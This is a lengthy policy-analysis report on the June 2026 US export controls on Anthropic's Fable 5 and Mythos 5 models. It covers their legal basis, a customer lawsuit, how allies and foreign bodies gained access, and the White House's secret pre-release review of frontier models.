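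The licensing policy shows that the section is poorly suited to a worldwide control. BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, and applicants must supply everything they know about the military-intelligence user. That makes sense for a shipment that might reach the GRU. But if Anthropic had applied on behalf of a hospital in Belgium, it would have had no such user to describe, and BIS would still have presumed denial.

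The other power Lutnick cited is not limited to certain countries. Section 4817 of the 2018 Act requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text LegalFix reproduces also allows interim controls, which the Secretary can impose simply by telling a company that it needs a licence. Congress therefore expected Commerce to act sometimes by letter before writing a general rule. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* reports an earlier worldwide control on emerging technologies, covering quantum computing items and advanced chipmaking equipment, though BIS made it by published rule.

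The difficulty is deciding which technologies qualify. Section 4817 authorises controls on technology that the government has identified through a particular process. The U.S. Code requires the President to run this process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. According to the text on FindLaw, they must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home and whether controls would slow its spread, and they must allow a period for public comment. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* describes the result as a "regular-order" process, which Congress chose over a proposal to expand government screening of American investment abroad.

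Liccardo and the other members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process before treating the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the steps. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place, which makes the question harder to answer. The government's best response is that the control is "interim", and a temporary control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comment, which could take months. That is a reasonable explanation of why Congress allowed letters, but it does not explain how Commerce could control a technology that nobody had yet identified. The statute attaches even interim controls to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

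The military-intelligence section lets BIS act at once against any item, but it concerns only the military-intelligence services of a few countries. Section 4817 can apply worldwide, but only after a process that Commerce does not appear to have completed. Neither provision says that remote use is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives voted to fill that gap five months before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the 2018 Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary decided that such use could seriously endanger national security or foreign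 policy. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about the risk that any planned regulation is meant to address and its likely economic effect, but it would not need their approval.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The referral was still the bill's latest action in June, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*.

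Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a companion bill with Senator Wyden, said in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners trained models on American chips over the internet. This is useful evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in 2025 and 2026, but it is not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and courts are wary of using an unenacted bill to interpret a 2018 Act.

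The two versions would also affect allies very differently. The House definition covers any foreign person, so it could support an order as broad as Lutnick's. McCormick's office describes the Senate version as covering foreigners from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use items on the Commerce Control List through cloud infrastructure. That version would not cover a customer in Paris. It probably would not cover any model either, because the control list has had no entry for model weights since BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

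BIS has found a way around this lack of authority for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November rule as a way to stop buyers from evading chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for the chips, which are physically shipped. BIS cannot use this method for a model that runs in Virginia, because only the model's answers leave the building.

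The Treasury already uses another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to apply its Russia sanctions to certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But Congress barred the use of that Act against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and Lutnick did not invoke the Act.

### Four cases

The disagreement is easier to see in particular transactions.

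If a bank in Lisbon downloads a closed model's weights from a server in Oregon, that is an export on any reading of the rules, since the bank gets a copy of the technology. The control list has no entry for weights, so the bank's supplier would need a licence only if a rule about end uses or end users applied, or if BIS had sent it a letter requiring one. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are generally outside the EAR.

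Suppose a translator in Paris asks Fable 5 to correct a contract. The text goes to an American server and comes back corrected, much like the data in BIS's 2014 opinion. On that view, Anthropic has exported no software, and the corrected contract contains no controlled technology. If the translator instead asked for and received the design of a missile guidance system, Anthropic would probably have exported technology. Lutnick's order required a licence for both requests.

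If Anthropic employs a Canadian in California to work directly on the weights, the access is probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export to Canada, according to the Harvard Law Review. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep away the researchers who would fix the flaw. If the Canadian works for an insurance company and only types questions into the model, the 2009 opinion suggests that nothing has been exported. Lutnick evidently disagreed. His second letter lifted the licence requirement for approved organisations and their foreign employees "including deemed exports and reexports" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Those words would have been unnecessary if an employee had never needed a licence to use the model.

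Finally, an American consultancy uses Fable 5 to check a German client's software and emails the client a report. The consultancy's query takes place within the United States and is not an export, provided no foreign employee is involved. Emailing the report exports the report, not the model, and needs a licence only if the contents are controlled, just as it would if a human consultant had written it. The result may change if the consultancy builds Fable 5 into a website where the client types questions directly, because the client is then using the model through the consultancy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for hidden connections like this, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, so it was unclear whether the consultancy would have broken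 the law or merely exposed Anthropic to a penalty.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (case number 1:26-cv-02225). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors while the models were offline. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued. Anthropic did not join the suit.

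Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials. A judge who reached these arguments would have had to consider whether remote use is an export.

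No judge ruled on the question. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Federal courts decide live disputes, so a case usually ends once the government withdraws the order being challenged. A judge may still continue if the government could easily repeat what it did, or if such orders tend to end before any court can rule on them. Legion had an argument on both grounds, because the controls lasted eighteen days and Lutnick had reserved the power to restore them. But a small company that has its software working again has little reason to pay for a test case. Anthropic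 had a larger stake, but it also had future models to release and had just promised to cooperate with the government on them.

The withdrawal therefore left Commerce free to make the same claim again. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. A Dutch hospital that buys access to an American model can cite three advisory opinions under which its use is not an export, but Commerce has already acted once on the opposite view. If Commerce did so again, the hospital could not count on its contract to preserve its access, since a contract had not kept Legion online. It would also depend on the developer to apply for a licence, because Lutnick told Anthropic, not its customers, to apply in his letter. Even if the hospital sued on the first day, it would probably be without the model until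 a judge ruled or the government changed its mind.

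## Who may use a restricted model, and for how long

If Commerce restricted a model again, a Dutch hospital could regain access in four ways. The developer could obtain an export licence that covered the hospital, or Commerce could exempt the hospital by name. A published rule could exempt everyone in the Netherlands. Officials could also tell the developer privately that they had no objection. The doctors would have the same access at first, but who decides and how the permission can end differ in each case.

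| Form of permission | Who decides | How long it lasts | How it can end early | What the hospital could plan on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | BIS, usually with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Four years as a rule | BIS suspends or revokes it, without notice if it chooses | A written end date, which BIS may bring forward |
| Exemption for named users | The Commerce Secretary | No fixed term | The Secretary removes a name or changes the requirement | Access for the present |
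| Standing exception for listed countries | BIS, by published rule | Until BIS changes the rule | BIS publishes a new rule or sends the developer a letter that overrides the old one | Access without applying, on terms anyone can read |
| Informal approval | The developer and the officials it consults | No fixed term | The developer closes the account | Whatever its contract and the developer's goodwill provide |

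### Individual licences

Lutnick's order of 12 June required Anthropic to apply for individual licences, the most formal kind of permission. The EAR give the departments 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, and that period can be paused while they wait for information. The order lasted eighteen days, so even if Anthropic had applied for a licence for the hospital on the first day, Lutnick might well have withdrawn the requirement before anyone ruled on the application.

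A licence normally lasts four years, though BIS can set a shorter term. An emergency licence expires by the end of the month following the one in which BIS issues it. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice before it expires.

The hospital would lose the model on the day the licence lapsed, because under the reading of the law that Commerce adopted in June, a foreigner's use of a model is itself an export. When a licence for machine tools expires, the maker has to stop shipping them, but the buyer keeps the tools already delivered. The hospital's licence could also lose much of its value long before it expired. Lutnick's order named two particular models, and Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5 less than three months after the original, so a four-year licence for Mythos 5 alone would soon have covered an outdated model.

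No time-limited licence for access to a frontier model had become public by early December 2026, so there are no holders, dates or renewal terms to compare. Commerce could have issued one without announcing it, because the 2018 Act generally keeps licence applications confidential. But Anthropic needed licences only between 12 and 30 June, and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were based on a government request.

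The best guide to how such a licence might work is how the United States has treated foreign-owned chip factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, own plants there that depend on American equipment. When the United States restricted that equipment in October 2022, it gave both companies permission to keep receiving it for one year. In October 2023 BIS made the permission open-ended by widening the plants' status as "validated end users", foreign buyers that can receive listed items without a separate licence for each sale.

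On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status in 120 days. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. At the end of December the two companies received approvals for 2026, so they would have to seek permission again for 2027.

The open-ended permission had lasted a little over two years, about half as long as an ordinary licence. It had no set end date, but nobody had promised that it would be permanent. Yearly approval gives Washington a chance each year to check what a plant is making and to bargain over it. It also makes long investments harder for companies to justify, because a chip plant takes years to pay for itself and its owner can be sure of supplies only until the next renewal.

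Still, Samsung and SK Hynix had four months' warning, while Anthropic's foreign customers had none. A hospital on a yearly licence would at least know when to have another supplier ready, and it could probably switch faster than a chipmaker can move a factory. But it could not stock up on a model's answers before the deadline, as a factory can with spare parts, because it would not know what its doctors will need to ask.

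### Exemptions for named users

Lutnick's exemption of 26 June, which let selected American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5, shows why approving users by name is attractive. According to Axios, Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the chance that they would reach someone the US government wanted to keep out. With a list, officials can check who owns each organisation, which mattered to them after the argument over SK Telecom. They can also add the most urgent users first. Commerce drew up its list within two weeks, less time than an ordinary licence application would have taken.

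Semafor reported that foreign governments, companies and consumers left off the list still did not know when they would get either model. It was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns, so a foreign hospital could not tell what it or its supplier would have to do to qualify. Organisations on the list had less security than a licence formally gives its holder, because Lutnick could remove them at any time and had not said how long their access would last.

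### Standing exceptions for listed countries

The EAR already contain exceptions of this kind for ordinary goods. One, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters send many controlled items to more than 30 friendly countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, if the buyer first agrees in writing to certain conditions. The exception has no expiry date, and its terms are public. Frontier models have no such exception because no published rule restricts them.

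Published rules can change quickly too. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new chip rule on 15 November 2026, and four days later exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to buyers in five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. According to the bureau's announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign buyer who wanted the rule changed would therefore have to persuade officials outside the bureau.

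The same rule shows that Washington can favour certain companies in a country it does not otherwise favour. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes American-owned buyers from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. An American group's data centre in Singapore could therefore get chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one. If BIS wrote a similar rule for models, an American hospital chain with a branch in Singapore would have easier access to them than local hospitals.

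A standing exception would protect allies from routine delays but perhaps not from another order like the one of 12 June. BIS can suspend licence exceptions without notice. The section on military intelligence that Lutnick cited also allows almost no licence exceptions, so a letter based on it could stop exports that a country-wide exception would otherwise allow. The Dutch hospital would be safe from such a letter only if BIS wrote the new exception into that section.

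### Informal approval

Most foreign access to Mythos has depended on informal approval. No published rule required a licence when Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, but the company discussed its choices with the administration. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also described the planned release of Mythos 5 to those members as a collaboration with the government. When officials objected to SK Telecom, it lost its access without a formal order.

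Informal approval can be quick and can adapt to a new model without a rule change, which is a serious advantage when developers release models every few months. But a foreign organisation that gets no access may not know whether the company or the government refused, and it has no decision to appeal. This remained a problem after 30 June, because Anthropic still consulted officials about which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

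### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

Allied governments asked for something firmer at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, which opened on 15 June, three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources on a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. Delegates discussed it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

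The hospital's access would depend on whether Washington trusted countries or individual companies. If the Netherlands were a trusted partner, the hospital could use the model even if no one in Washington had heard of it. But US officials would have to rely on the Dutch authorities to spot a front company for Russian intelligence, and a quarrel between the two governments could put every Dutch user's access at risk. If Washington trusted companies instead, it could check each one and exclude any that worried it. That would suit banks, power companies and others large enough to get officials' attention, but a provincial hospital might wait a long time for approval. Washington could also combine the two approaches by approving a country and letting its government vet the users, though no public account shows that the leaders got that far.

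European leaders at Evian lobbied for Europe to count as a trusted partner, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further, saying the potential of these technologies should be available to all countries. The newspaper's diplomatic sources called the talks "delicate and evolving". The sources argued that sharing innovations among trusted partners would help keep China from catching up, which is also Washington's reason for the controls.

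The G7 summit produced no scheme for broadening access. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents "trusted partners" as a compromise under which chosen states or companies would join "a clearly defined circle of trust". That makes the idea sound more settled than it was, because the diplomats had not agreed what kind of member the circle would have.

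Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter of 26 June, nine days after the summit, but his "certain trusted partners" were all American. OpenAI also called the first approved users of GPT-5.6 trusted partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By the end of June the phrase could refer to an allied state, a foreign company, an American power company or one of OpenAI's customers. It had no agreed definition, so a government that Washington called trusted could not infer that its hospitals would get a model.

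Macron got progress within weeks, because Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. This ended the ban that the scheme was meant to exempt allies from, so the scheme became much less urgent. The wider talks continued, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue that was expected to cover frontier models. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Washington was willing to work with them on supplying the AI industry while restricting their access to its products.

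Governments outside the G7 also wanted a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should help design them, so that all of them applied similar standards and none had a system imposed on it. By early December 2026, no public agreement had settled who the trusted partners were, how a country or company could become one, or how it could lose that status.

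### Who outside the United States has had Mythos

Project Glasswing was meant to reach well beyond the United States. It began in April with about 50 partners, and in early June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The total matches the roughly 200 firms that Wingrove and Metz say had access to Mythos early that month.

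That total probably overstates how many could use the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* counts both NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among about 200 members, but ENISA did not begin testing until September. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued the planned expansion. No public list shows how many of the 150 organisations have received a working account since then, or in which countries. The technology site tbreak reported that access to Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was limited to a set of American organisations and that Anthropic had not confirmed any access for the Emirates.

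Reports conflict on whether British banks had access to Mythos by mid-June. In early June The Next Web wrote that British financial institutions had recently gained access, but on 16 June Reuters wrote that Anthropic had not made Mythos available to any European bank. Both could be right if Reuters meant banks in the EU, or if British banks had permission but no working accounts yet. Even if The Next Web was right, British banks waited through most of the spring, while JPMorganChase was one of the launch partners in April. Whether British banks have had access since the controls ended is not public.

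**ENISA.** Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings about EU access to Mythos from the spring onward. The talks stalled, and Commission officials eventually flew to San Francisco to press their case. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing.

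When Lutnick's order arrived, the EU had been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model but did not yet have it. Chatham House nevertheless describes the EU as losing access within days. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on the terms. The order therefore interrupted preparations rather than any work ENISA was doing with the model.

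After the controls ended, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. In the meantime, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

The American order explains only part of that delay. The licence requirement was in force for eighteen of the about 100 days between Bloomberg's report and the Commission's confirmation. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that the nature and scope of ENISA's access were in dispute for months. Some of the remaining delay may have come from Anthropic's continuing consultations with Washington, but the terms of access were also unsettled before the order. A stable American policy would have prevented an interruption for the EU, but it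 would not have guaranteed access in June.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to its new model much faster than Anthropic did. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because ENISA already had a working relationship with OpenAI, having received an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Still, the quick access shows that US policy in September allowed an EU agency to get a powerful new model soon after release when the developer was ready to provide it.

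By then the EU also had some leverage. On 2 August, the AI Act's obligations for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if it had to. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether this pressure helped. At last report, ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defensive work and did not have version 5.1. ENISA and the Commission are preparing a secure platform for testing advanced models. It is due by the end of 2026 and could shorten future talks about safeguards.

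Britain had the strongest record of access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it. The model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI later received a newer version.

The institute was also using Mythos 5 less than a month after the controls ended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran seven models, including Mythos 5, through 122 attempts at simulated attacks between 25 and 28 July. Techzine's statement that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after 30 June therefore cannot be right for the whole summer.

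Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations did get the model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, and no published export rule required it to withhold the model from AISI, so British officials could only guess whether the company had acted on a request from Washington, anticipated one or had reasons of its own.

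Observers disagreed about what the decision meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, the American testing body. On that view, excluding AISI also deprives the United States of some of the best available testing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson played the matter down, telling ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

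The Next Web suggested judging the episode by Anthropic's next launch. If AISI received that model before release, the omission of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. If it did not, and OpenAI also stopped sharing, AISI would lose the access its work depends on. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on laboratories volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

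## Government review before release, and whether it is voluntary

Officially, the US government's own review of new models also depends on laboratories volunteering them. President Trump created the review with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order only outlines the review. Officials set out the details two months later in a separate framework, which they have refused to publish, so most of what outsiders know comes from the order and from how the government has since treated particular models.

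### What the order provides

Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review, with advice from other departments.

They first had to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Since the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might not be covered.

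Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could calculate whether its model had passed 10^26 training operations. The new order's threshold is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company has to ask whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model.

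The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting its trade secrets, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The stated aim of that early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

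The 30-day limit applies to the period before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before release. The text doesn't limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. If officials tested a model for 30 days and selected partners then used it for another two weeks, the public would wait more than six weeks, and no one would have exceeded the limit.

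Section 3 of the order also states that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 to make a developer wait, but the clause does not stop them from using other laws, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers. Lutnick's export controls of 12 June therefore did not breach the order, even if they went against its spirit. Section 5 also creates no enforceable rights, so a company still waiting on day 31 could not sue under the order.

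The text leaves it unclear who does most of the testing. The NSA is in charge of the threshold, while NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has only an advisory role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the assessments might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. But according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. White House officials were fighting over who should review models and how much the public should see.

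### The draft Trump did not sign

Trump planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the signing that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico's report that David Sacks had raised the industry's concerns with Trump the night before. Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and that a voluntary process might become mandatory. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend.

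Review was already voluntary in the leaked text of the May version, although some press accounts described it as mandatory and said Trump then softened it. The clause disclaiming a licensing requirement is the same, word for word, in the version he signed. The important change was the reduction of the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

Shortening the review was a real concession to the industry. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5 twelve weeks after the original, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained its developer's best. But the shorter period gives testers less time to find a flaw, and the Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the order is that the review may be too short to identify risks. Some of Trump's supporters wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign the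 May draft.

### GPT-5.6

The government used the new approach before the framework was ready. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

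Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. The review process is supposed to be voluntary, but Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed to the request and opened the model to a small group on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company did not want this arrangement to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". On X, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

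OpenAI's own tests gave the government some reason for caution. Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI placed Sol below the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy, but conceded that no benchmark captures every way someone might combine a model with other tools.

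The case for holding back the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, was weaker, but it had some basis. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with that of its existing GPT-5.5, but it also reported that all three new models improved strongly on another hacking test when they had more time to reason.

CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and two days later OpenAI released all three models to the public, ending a thirteen-day preview. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

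The White House denied having cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But according to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. Both statements can be literally true, because no published rule required OpenAI to wait, but it still waited until officials had no more objections.

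### GPT-6 and other later models

The extent of the government's influence over later releases is less clear. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch (Forlini, 2026). Sharing a model for testing is a much smaller concession than letting officials decide who can buy it, and CAISI had already been testing unreleased models for some time.

OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, this time citing its own safety policy. Astra was the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed the model for extra safety testing. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers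 were to follow within days. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided later that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Because OpenAI has restricted releases on its own initiative, it might have chosen to stage GPT-5.6 too, but Altman said that he was planning an open launch.

But officials were still vetting customers in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government index of documents about the review. The index lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The account does not say which models. The last message came two weeks after Astra's release and more than two months after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale, so GPT-5.6 was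 not the only model for which officials vetted customers.

The index ends before the releases of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so it does not cover how officials handled either model. Both companies had already agreed to some government testing before release, but those commitments do not establish whether officials could delay a release or choose its first customers.

### The framework that nobody may read

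The secret framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July, the day before the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and went through it with companies the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details.

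Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classified the cyber benchmark but not the framework. Many people therefore expected to read the framework. A White House official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft.

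A small laboratory that was not invited has to decide what to build and when to promise it to customers without knowing whether its model will need a review or what the review will involve. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this helps the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, which favours open models, did attend the August meetings, where participants discussed such models. Open developers have more at stake than companies selling remote access because they cannot withdraw published weights if officials object.

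People from across American politics soon asked for the text. The senators who wrote to the administration in early August wanted information about the framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for "the parameters of the process". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised what it called a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework".

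The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the government's first response as 132 pages long and revealing very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the documents identifying the trusted partners.

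On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. It said no part of them could be separated out and published. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement over the documents in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed in early November.

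The government claims in its letter that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials cited the exemption for classified information, among other grounds, to withhold it, although the White House official's remark in August had implied that it was unclassified. They may have classified it since, or it may contain details of the classified benchmark.

On legal authority, they cite a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They are withholding that draft too, so the public cannot see which law, if any, officials think allows them to vet a private company's customers. The government might not need a statute for a purely voluntary arrangement, since it can ask a company for a favour without one, but it would need one to punish a refusal.

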